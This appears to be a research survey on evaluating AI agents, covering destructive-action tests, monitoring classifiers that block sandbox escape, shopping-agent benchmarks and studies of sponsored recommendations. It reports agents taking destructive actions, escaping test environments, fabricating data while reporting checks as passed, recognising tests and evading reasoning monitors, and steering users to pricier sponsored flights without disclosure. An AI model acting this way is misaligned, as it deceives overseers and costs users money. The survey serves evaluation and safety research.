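Developers now place agents in simulated workplaces and count the improper actions they take. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two new models took fewer such actions than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same as it on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for destructive actions in Claude Code. The testers wrote the beginning of the model's response and let the model continue, which can put it in a situation it would rarely reach unaided. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

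Those figures come from staged tests, which show how a model behaves once it is in a risky situation, so they don't mean that the model damages something in every fifth task. Anthropic's monitoring, which estimates how often harmful behaviour occurs overall, found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, though monitoring can miss cases.

Rare behaviour requires a lot of testing. If a harmful action has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

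P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An action that happens once in 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. Evaluators would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to notice the action in the trajectory.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. An earlier, much smaller search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered only while gathering records for METR.

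Reviewing transcripts afterwards can't undo the harm, so Anthropic also tries to stop agents during a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that flags attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company built tools to block the actions disclosed in October, and in its tests they blocked all the known cases. That is encouraging, but we'd expect tools built in response to these cases to do well on them, and new kinds of action are a harder test.

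### Reports that leave out obstacles

Users usually learn what an agent did from its final report. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much less common.

An agent's report on its work can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a date bug and check the result against last year's bookings. The agent can't find the bookings, so it makes up ten and reports only that all checks passed. The user would probably assume that the agent had used the real bookings. Hidden tests would not catch the omission if the fix was correct.

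To measure omissions, an evaluator can remove a necessary file, let the agent work, and check whether its report mentions the problem. This check needs a separate score, because an agent that finds a good substitute for the file has done well only if it tells the user, who otherwise can't judge the result.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests for harmful actions are useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would in real use. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

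A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *q* be the share of test runs that a model recognises, *t* its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and *r* its rate when it believes the task is real. The test then measures

observed rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Suppose a model never deletes files without permission when it detects a test, but does so in 10% of all other tasks. If it detects 80% of test runs, the observed rate is 2%. If a newer version detects 90%, the rate falls to 1%. The newer version looks twice as safe, although it would delete files just as often in real use.

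These numbers are invented. Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, so GPT-6.2 Astra may have taken fewer improper actions because it is more careful. But the lower count would be stronger evidence of this if the model had shown fewer signs of recognising tests. Evaluators can't solve this problem by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because it might recognise one without mentioning it.

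Replicas add to the difficulty if they contain details that look artificial, such as an empty inbox or a shop with only ten products. Evaluators can make replicas more realistic and compare test results with records of ordinary use. If an agent asks before deleting files in tests but often doesn't ask in ordinary use, evaluators have reason to distrust the test.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real task as an exercise. If Anthropic is right about the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was entering sample text in a real police form.

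## EComAgentBench and RealWorldShop: did the agent buy what the person wanted?

By late 2026, shopping agents could take an order through to payment. Meta's agent, Muse, keeps comparing products after its user closes the app. It needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, pay through a digital wallet without access to the card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase, such as a fingerprint scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the company expects users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, product type or time period.

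A person who approves each order has a chance to notice a bad choice. If they approve purchases in advance, they may not see the shoes until the box arrives, so it matters much more whether the agent understood what they wanted.

### Checking a purchase against a list

WebShop, an early benchmark from 2022, simulates one shop with over a million Amazon products. The agent receives a written request, and a program scores its purchase by how much the product's features overlap with a target product's. If the request is for blue running shoes in size 42 for under €100, an agent that buys a black pair meeting the other requirements loses credit only for the colour.

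This works if the request contains everything that matters. If it leaves out the muddy trails, an agent that buys road shoes still gets full marks. The list also stays fixed, whereas a real buyer might see the prices and decide to spend less. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shopping Companion* that WebShop covers only a single session, so an agent never has to remember a preference from an earlier one. They hid preferences in long conversation histories about other subjects, such as Italian recipes and birthday plans. GPT-5 succeeded on fewer than 70% of the tasks, often because it recommended a product without checking its details.

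### EComAgentBench: preferences in three places

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) splits each shopper's hidden intent between the request, a stored profile and answers to questions. The team, from the online marketplace Shopee, used a catalogue of 3.7 million Amazon products and 21.4 million reviews. To create a task, a program picks a target product and turns its features into requirements. A model writes the request and invents the shopper only after that, so it can't change the correct answer.

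One task is to find a wireless phone charger:

| Where the requirement is | How the agent gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Reads it at the start | A micro-USB socket, described as an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector" |
| Profile | Opens the shopper's profile | Black |
| Shopper's answers | Asks a question containing a trigger word, such as "stars" | An average rating of at least 3.5 stars |

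The profile belongs to an imaginary logistics coordinator in Chicago who has a cat and likes bouldering, none of which affects the score. The shopper's answers follow a script, so every agent gets the same answer to the same question. If a question contains no trigger word, the shopper says they aren't sure and asks for something more specific. Sensible questions sometimes fail to get the answer, as happened with 24 of the 651 well-aimed questions in one check.

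Working backwards from a product listing can produce requirements that no real shopper would have. The same request specifies a phone with the "2-COIN operating system", apparently an error in the catalogue. The team kept such errors so that every requirement would match the data.

The agent has up to 100 steps and must recommend one product. It succeeds if it recommends the target or another product that meets all of the task's requirements, of which there are about ten. A model judge checks the alternatives. Since 95.5% of the successful recommendations were the target itself, errors by the judge could have little effect on the results.

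| Model | Tasks correct | Requirements met: request | Requirements met: profile | Requirements met: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
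| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

Every model did better on requirements in the request than on those in the other two places. Almost all of them read the profile, so most of their failures on profile requirements came from not using what they had read. The models also had difficulty with preferences that the request only hinted at, like the "trapezoidal" connector. Average accuracy was 51.8% on tasks with at most one such hint and 27.2% on tasks with three or more.

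GPT-5.4 met more requirements than Opus 4.6 but got fewer tasks fully right. Opus finished only 84.6% of its runs, and about two-thirds of those were correct. GPT-5.4 finished nearly all of its runs but more often recommended a product that missed a requirement. A wrong product is usually worse for a shopper than no recommendation, especially if the agent can pay, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

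The last column shows only whether the product met the requirement, so an agent can score well without knowing about it. Opus asked an average of 0.3 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asked 3.8, yet their scores in that column are close. An agent that finds the target from the other clues also satisfies the preferences it never asked about. Many chargers have at least 3.5 stars, so an agent could also meet that requirement by chance. The benchmark is therefore better at testing whether an agent finds a fully specified product than whether it asks good questions.

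Du and colleagues note that most products are related to electronics, that all tasks are in English, and that the invented profiles may reflect the biases of the model that wrote them. The tasks also leave out baskets with several products and everything after the purchase.

### RealWorldShop: a customer who changes their mind

Scripted answers can't show how an agent copes when a customer rejects a suggestion or cuts the budget. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used the model Kimi K2.6 to play the customer. The benchmark, developed with the Chinese retailer JD.com, has 3.28 million products, about 1,200 shopping scenarios and more than 2,000 invented profiles.

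In one scenario, an impatient simulated customer with a small flat asks for "something useful for my kitchen". They later mention the lack of counter space, reject an appliance as too big, change the budget and ask for a set of products that work together. A hidden plan determines when the customer reveals each fact. The agent sees only part of the customer's profile and has to learn the rest from the conversation. The conversation ends when the customer decides to buy, gives up or has received 30 replies.

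GPT-5.5 then judges each session in three stages. It scores individual replies, then how the agent handled the whole conversation, and finally decides whether the session led to a purchase decision that the customer could act on and that fitted the catalogue. People checked 150 sessions and gave exactly the same rating as the judge 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the measure.

GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the seven general models, at 71%, and the average was 54%. All seven scored better on individual replies than on whole conversations. The success rate was 72% when the customer wanted one clearly described product, but 48% when the agent had to revise a set of products.

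Customers who left early had usually been talking to an agent that lost track of what they had said. On a scale from 0 to 2, agents averaged 0.23 for tracking the customer's needs in sessions that ended early and 0.98 in other sessions. The score for asking questions fell much less. Yang and colleagues conclude that customers leave because the agent forgets what they said. But the judge could see how each session ended, and may have given the agent lower scores because the customer left.

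The team built a better harness, which records what the customer has accepted, rejected and changed, and checks recommendations against that record. The harness raised the success rate of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B from 55% to 71%, level with GPT-5, and extra training raised the rate to 82%.

The simulated customer makes these results easier to repeat but less certain to apply to people. Kimi K2.6 played the customer and was also one of the agents tested, with the second-best success rate among the general models. It may interpret requests more accurately when the same model wrote them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can favour certain writing styles and that simulated customers may not hesitate, react emotionally or buy on impulse as people do. The benchmark also doesn't fully cover returns, refunds or price comparison across platforms. Returns would be particularly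 useful evidence because buyers may discover only after delivery that a product doesn't suit them.

### Comparing several shops

*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) tests price comparison across four simulated electronics shops with different layouts and product descriptions. The 91 tasks range from finding every offer for a particular processor to buying the cheapest one. An agent completes a search task only if it returns all the correct offers and no others.

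With the best setup for each kind of task, GPT-5.4 completed 100% of the tasks that only required filling a basket or checking out, but only 63% of those that required finding the cheapest product. It completed 75% of the tasks that required finding the cheapest offer for a named product and buying it.

WebMall's scores don't measure how much a mistake would cost. An agent fails whether it misses the lowest price by €1 or €100. Agents shopping on real sites may also be unable to visit the cheapest shop. Steele reports that Amazon blocked Muse almost immediately.

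### Getting every order right

Someone who lets an agent place an order every week needs to know how likely it is to get every order right, as well as its average success rate. Evaluators use pass^k for the chance that all *k* repeated attempts succeed. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ, as with the steps of a long task. An agent with a 90% chance of success per attempt would get eight in a row right about 43% of the time.

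Coding evaluations often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With eight independent attempts that each have a 90% chance of success, pass@k is almost 100%. This measure makes sense when a programmer can test eight patches and keep one that works, but not when a shopper has to pay for every order, including the wrong ones.

An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%, but over eight attempts at each task, A's pass^k is 43% and B's is 90%. Users can learn which orders B gets wrong and place those themselves, but they have to check every order A places.

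Yang and colleagues ran each system five times but reported only the mean. GPT-5's mean of 71% could mean that its pass^5, the share of sessions that succeed in all five runs, was 18% if every session was equally likely to fail, or 71% if the same sessions succeeded each time. Du and colleagues ran each model once per task, so their results don't measure how consistent an agent is.

### A poor choice or an unauthorised one

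An agent that buys road shoes for a trail runner has made a poor choice. If it pays €120 for the right trail shoes when the limit was €100, the choice is good but the purchase is unauthorised. Mastercard describes the opposite problem, where a payment is technically authorised but doesn't reflect what the user intended. A test should score choice and permission separately, because an agent can get either one right without the other.

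These benchmarks measure little of this. EComAgentBench includes 33 tasks in which the price after discounts must fit a budget, but its agents only recommend products. WebMall's agents do check out, but the grader scores only which offers they bought.

A test of permission could use a simulated shop and record the following:

| Permission | What to record | Possible failure in the shoe order |
|---|---|---|
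| Spending limit | The full amount charged, including delivery and tax, over all orders | The shoes cost €95, but delivery brings the total to €104 |
| Confirmation | What the user saw and approved, and what the shop charged | The user approves one pair and the agent orders two |
| Substitutions | Changes to the product, size or seller, and whether the agent asked first | Size 42 sells out, so the agent buys size 43 |
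| Recurring charges | Subscriptions and free trials that remain after the order | Free delivery comes with a membership that costs money after a month |

An agent that never bought anything would pass all four checks. Evaluators should therefore also test purchases that the user has clearly authorised, and count how often the agent stops without a good reason. For example, if the only suitable shoes cost €110, they could run the same task with spending limits of €100 and €120. The agent should ask before exceeding the first limit and buy the shoes under the second.

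The approval screens in Muse and ChatGPT Wallet should prevent many unauthorised payments whatever the model does. If users start approving purchases in advance, the software will have to enforce the limits without a person checking each total.

### Who pays for a wrong order

In September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). For example, an agent might enter a customer's card details directly into a website or steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. The banks said customers were enthusiastic about the technology but didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong. A month later, PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on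 Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reported that major US banks were detecting and removing such agents.

The user may have to pay for an agent's mistake. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to someone who has borrowed a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the payment as authorised. This account relies on Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, and a court or regulator might see a particular case differently. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which draws on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability unresolved.

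Card protections may sometimes help. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that protects against incorrect purchases by AI. OpenAI says its wallet preserves existing protections for eligible disputes. But a buyer who approved the wrong shoes with a fingerprint may struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Kiplinger also reports Painter's advice to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance.

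Neither The Express Tribune nor Kiplinger says how much money has already been lost, and none of the benchmarks described here measures such losses. Peeters and colleagues mention two other benchmarks. Amazon-Bench examines how safely agents behave, and ShoppingComp includes product searches where safety is critical. Estimating actual losses would require records of refunds, disputes and fraud, along with the number of orders that agents placed.

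Success rates can't replace those records. Suppose one agent gets 20 orders in 1,000 wrong and each return costs the buyer €10, or €200 in total. Another gets one order in 1,000 wrong, but it sends €500 to a fake shop and the buyer never recovers the money. The second agent has the better success rate, 99.9% against 98%, but loses more than twice as much money.

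## ACES and the sponsored-flight study: what sways a shopping agent

If ten pairs of trail shoes come in size 42 for under €100, a shopping agent has to pick one, and a grader with a list of requirements would accept any of them. The sellers, the shop and the company that runs the agent may care which pair it picks. Researchers can measure what influences the choice without knowing the right answer. They randomly vary one thing about a product, such as its place on the page, and count how often the agent buys it.

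### A shop for experiments

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a mock online shop for testing what sways shopping agents. It shows eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to choose something that would suit a typical person, then puts one product in the basket. There are no separate product pages, so everything the agent needs is on one screen.

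The figures below come from the team's detailed October 2025 results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which reasoned before answering. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, summarises the latest version of the study, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The broad findings are the same, so the pattern seems to hold for newer models.

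### When one product is clearly best

The team first checked whether agents could spot an obviously better deal. In one test, all eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it 63.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 9.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 0.5%.

The agents made more mistakes with ratings. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical products, GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash never missed it. The newer models almost always followed simple instructions about budget, colour or brand.

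The agents' explanations suggest that they sometimes missed the difference and sometimes noticed it but still passed over the better product, for example because they thought the low price might be a display error or because they preferred the "standard" price. A 1% discount is little reason for suspicion, though a cautious shopper might avoid a much cheaper listing.

Most of these price mistakes would cost the buyer very little. With a 10% discount, the three models in the main study failed at most 1.2% of the time. When the eight prices varied randomly by only around 30 cents, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest in 12.6% of trials.

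### A formula for the choice

For the main experiment, the team created about 500 versions of the page for each category. It shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. It also randomly assigned the labels "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" and a warning that only a few were left. Because all of this was random, an effect of the top row can't be due to better products appearing there.

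The team then fitted a standard choice model from economics, the conditional logit. The chance that the agent picks product *i* is

P(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where the sum covers every product on the page. The score *u* adds up the effects of position, labels, rating, price and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. Price and reviews enter as logarithms, so a 10% price cut has the same effect on the score of a cheap product as on that of an expensive one. With only two products, this becomes the formula that Arena uses to rank chat models.

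The formula can express a position effect, a change in how often an agent chooses a product that comes only from where the product appears, as a price cut. Here is an example with invented numbers. A page shows two identical pairs of shoes at €100, one in the top row and one in the bottom row. The agent scores each pair as

u = 0.8 × (1 if in the top row, otherwise 0) − 2 × ln(price)

The prices cancel out, so the agent picks the top pair with probability e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + 1), or about 69%. To draw level, the seller of the bottom pair has to multiply the price by a factor λ that adds 0.8 to its score:

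−2 × ln(λ) = 0.8, so λ = e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67

The bottom pair would have to cost €67 for the agent to choose it as often as the identical €100 pair in the top row, so the top row is worth a 33% price cut. If the bottom pair cost €80, the agent would still buy the €100 pair about 59% of the time.

Allouah and colleagues publish their results as price increases that a seller could get away with. Converted into price cuts, they show how much cheaper an otherwise equal rival would have to be to make up for lacking each advantage:

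| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 53% | 48% | 15% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 48% | 39% | 58% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 26% | 40% | 22% |
| Twice as many reviews | 16% | 27% | 15% |

The largest figures are the least certain because a 53% price cut is near the edge of what the experiment tested. About two-thirds of the random prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original.

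### Where the product appears

If an agent ignored position, eight identical products would each get 12.5% of its purchases. The fitted model predicts something quite different:

| Model | Most favoured place | Least favoured place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
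| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models select products from the top row more often, but they differ in which columns they select from most, so a shop can't assume that the same position is best for every agent.

Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to the position effect in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only weakened it in Gemini. Replacing the screenshot with a plain text list didn't remove the effect either, so the layout of the page can't be the whole cause. When the instructions also told the agents to prioritise price, they became far more sensitive to price and the "Overall Pick" label lost most of its influence, but some position effect remained.

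More reasoning may help. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents with field data on human shoppers. The study used five models, varied how much each one reasoned, and analyzed which listings an agent inspected separately from which one it chose. The agents searched more extensively than people. They were less likely to inspect listings further down, as people are, but the effect was smaller and, unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

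At the choice stage, position mattered mainly when the models did little reasoning. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed one. The ACES figures may therefore overstate the effect of position for agents that reason more before buying. They may still apply to cheap, fast agents, and users often can't tell how much reasoning a company has paid for.

### Labels and model updates

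With all three ACES models, the "Sponsored" label lowered a product's 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The "Overall Pick" label raised the same 10% chance to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The low-stock warning had little effect or a negative one.

Advertising can still help a product despite the penalty for "Sponsored", because sellers usually pay for a better position as well. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score and the label subtracts only 0.135. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row adds 0.344 and the label subtracts 0.263, which cancels most of the benefit.

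Agents' response to the "Overall Pick" label is more worrying for buyers. ACES assigned the label to products at random, so it carried no information about quality. An agent can't detect this, and on an honest site it might be right to trust the label. But a shop could also give the label to whichever product makes the shop the most money.

A model update can suddenly change which products a shopping agent buys, so a seller who has studied one version may have to start again with the next. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version. With the same products on the page, one Fitbit watch's share of the agent's purchases fell by 25.1 percentage points, and the office lamp the agent bought most often changed from one brand to another. The model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top one.

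### What sellers can write

Sellers write their own listings, though they don't control the ranking. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a product's features, a screenshot of the page and sales figures for the competing products, and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing anything. For a leather desk pad, the model moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front and added the word "large". The pad's market share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

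Rewriting a title gained the seller an average of 2.7 to 5.6 points across the eight categories, depending on the buyer. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, so the average comes largely from a few large gains. Only one seller on each page changed its title, and the gains could shrink if every seller did the same.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) introduced ABxLab, a system that sits between an agent and a shopping site and edits each page before the agent sees it. Researchers can change a price or rating, or insert a nudge, which is a short phrase meant to influence the agent's choice. The nudges worked in most product categories, though their effect depended on the exact wording. They largely determined the choice when price and ratings gave the agent no reason to prefer one product. Most agents also decided quickly instead of scrolling for more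 information.

The choices of ABxLab's agents seemed to depend more on which product was cheaper or better rated than on the size of the difference. This complicates the price cuts calculated from ACES, because such an agent may switch to a rival that is only a few euros cheaper, while a smooth formula predicts that the rival needs a large discount.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoided this problem by directly measuring the price increase that a cue offsets. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. If this happens at €112 for headphones that started at €100, the sentence offsets a 12% price increase.

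The audit ran 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, six of the cues looked equally strong, with the models choosing the product with the cue at least 95% of the time. But the extra amount a seller could charge by using one of these cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or €1.60 to €21.40 on a €100 product.

Some of the sentences give the agent a reason to choose the product. If over 10,000 customers bought a pair of headphones, that is weak evidence that they are good, although the agent in this test couldn't check the claim. Other sentences only change the wording. The cue "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" was tested against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which means the same thing, and was worth one of the largest premiums. Favoring one of two equivalent wordings is much better evidence of a bias than responding to customer numbers.

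Buecheler and colleagues also controlled for position effects by showing the product with the extra sentence first in half the trials and second in the other half. An agent that always took the first option would then choose each product 50% of the time and appear indifferent between them. For this reason, they left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models. The audit used only six pairs of products in each category, so its estimates for particular sentences are less precise than the number of trials suggests.

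### When the platform earns a commission

In all these tests, the agent was shopping for the customer. Many real agents will belong to companies that profit from particular purchases, and OpenAI has begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested how 23 models handle conflicts between the company's interests and the customer's.

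The model plays a booking company's assistant. In the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, the company suggests that the model prioritise flights from certain airlines, which pay the company a commission. Because this is only a suggestion, the model can recommend another flight without disobeying.

A user then asks for a flight on a fixed route and date. The model can choose between two flights, and the sponsored one costs almost twice as much. Details in the user's message suggest a well-paid or badly paid occupation. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. It chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's bias for or against an airline couldn't explain the result.

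Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

Reasoning didn't reliably protect the user here. It raised the sponsored rate for well-off users by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer users by 9.0, though the decrease could be due to chance. Reasoning can help an agent compare all the products on a page, but it doesn't settle whose interests should come first.

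### Cost to the user and profit for the company

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues told them the user's wealth and the size of the commission, then fitted another choice model:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c_n − c_s) / w + γ × r × c_s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The number α measures a general leaning towards the sponsored flight, β is the weight on the user's extra cost, and γ is the weight on the company's commission.

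If the flights cost €400 and €210, the extra €190 is nearly half the wealth of a user with €400, but less than 0.1% of the wealth of a user with €200,000. Most models' recommendations varied with the user's wealth. They varied less consistently with the size of the commission (1%, 10% or 20%), although a model that already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time had little room to change.

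Most of the models seem to have followed the company's suggestion by default rather than calculated its profit. They seem to have followed it less often when the harm to the user was obvious. But even when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

The two flights were otherwise equivalent, so richer users who paid more got nothing for the extra money, even if they would hardly notice it.

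### Interruptions and missing disclosures

In a second experiment, the user had already decided to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. GPT-4o then judged how the models described the two flights. The table combines results from both experiments, averaged over user types and reasoning settings. The last two columns include only replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative.

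| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Left out that it was sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of these five to push the sponsored flight and the most likely to leave out the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most likely to push the flight and the least likely to leave out the sponsorship. A single score for "sponsorship bias" would hide these differences. A booking site could make the omission less serious by adding its own "Sponsored" label, but a user who only hears the agent's summary would never see the label.

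The team found no false statements about the flights. Across all the models, 21% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price and 65% left out the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship could break US rules against deceptive advertising.

A third experiment covered requests unrelated to flights. When users asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but many also advertised a paid study service that the user no longer needed. When a predatory loan was relevant to a user's question, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the loan test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and both promoted the lender to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

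When told to serve only the customer, many models recommended the cheaper flight more often, but still not every time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Maier and colleagues found a more effective instruction. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Requesting a specific step may work better than appealing generally to loyalty, though the two studies tested different sets of models. The user also has to know to ask for the table, and an agent that shops unattended will make one only if its instructions already require it.

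### Why "sponsored" has opposite effects

In ACES, a "Sponsored" label makes an agent less likely to choose a product, but in the flight study most models favour the sponsored option even when it costs almost twice as much. These results can both hold because the two studies present sponsorship to the agent in different ways.

An ACES agent is told to find a good product for someone. A sponsored label on a listing suggests that the seller paid for attention, so it is reasonable for a buyer's assistant to discount the product slightly. In the flight study, the company that deploys the model states the preference for sponsors in the part of the prompt that normally contains the model's instructions, so favoring the sponsored flight is part of the agent's task.

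An advertiser whose label doesn't influence an agent could therefore still influence it by paying the company that runs the agent. A shop that tested its agent only with labelled listings, as in ACES, would not detect this influence.

The studies also differ in their models, products and number of options, so the explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could show the same flights with a visible label, the company's request, both or neither. If the explanation is right, the label alone should lower the sponsored flight's share and the request should raise it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) mentions a related study by Wadi and Ma that varies whom the shopping agent works for.

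### What should count as a bias?

Calling a choice biased implies that another choice would have been better, but ACES doesn't define a correct choice of stapler. This is less of a problem for position effects. If an agent buys a stapler in the top row but rejects the same stapler in the bottom row, at least one of those choices depended on something other than the stapler. Favoring the top row can be reasonable on an unfamiliar site, since shops may put good products there, but not after the user has told the agent to ignore position.

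Human behaviour is one possible standard for judging a shopping agent. The agents' response to price in ACES was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers, and people also favour products near the top. Comparing agents with people helps a shop predict how its sales will change when agents replace some of its customers. But human behaviour is a poor target for the agent, because people delegate shopping partly to avoid their own mistakes, and an agent that copied the average shopper would repeat them, including overpaying for products in the top row.

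The user's instructions are a better guide. We don't need a theory of welfare to say that an agent with a €100 limit shouldn't spend €120. But users leave many preferences unstated, as the hidden preferences in EComAgentBench show, and the agent has to infer them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for travel features from the choices they made. Hints that the user might like expensive options could make these amounts extreme, so an agent can respond to a real preference but exaggerate it.

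Most people presumably want a shopping agent to promote consumer welfare, meaning how well off the buyer ends up. The flight study can judge agents by this standard because its flights differ only in price and sponsorship, so the cheaper one is better for any user who has to pay. Most products differ in more ways, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* points out that an agent's selection doesn't tell us how much the buyer benefits.

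*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested human buyers, who chose an eBook after using a search page or talking to a model. The researchers randomly designated one in five books as "sponsored". When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, their share of choices rose to 26.8%, not significantly more than with a search page. The effect was much larger when the chatbot actively promoted them. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others.

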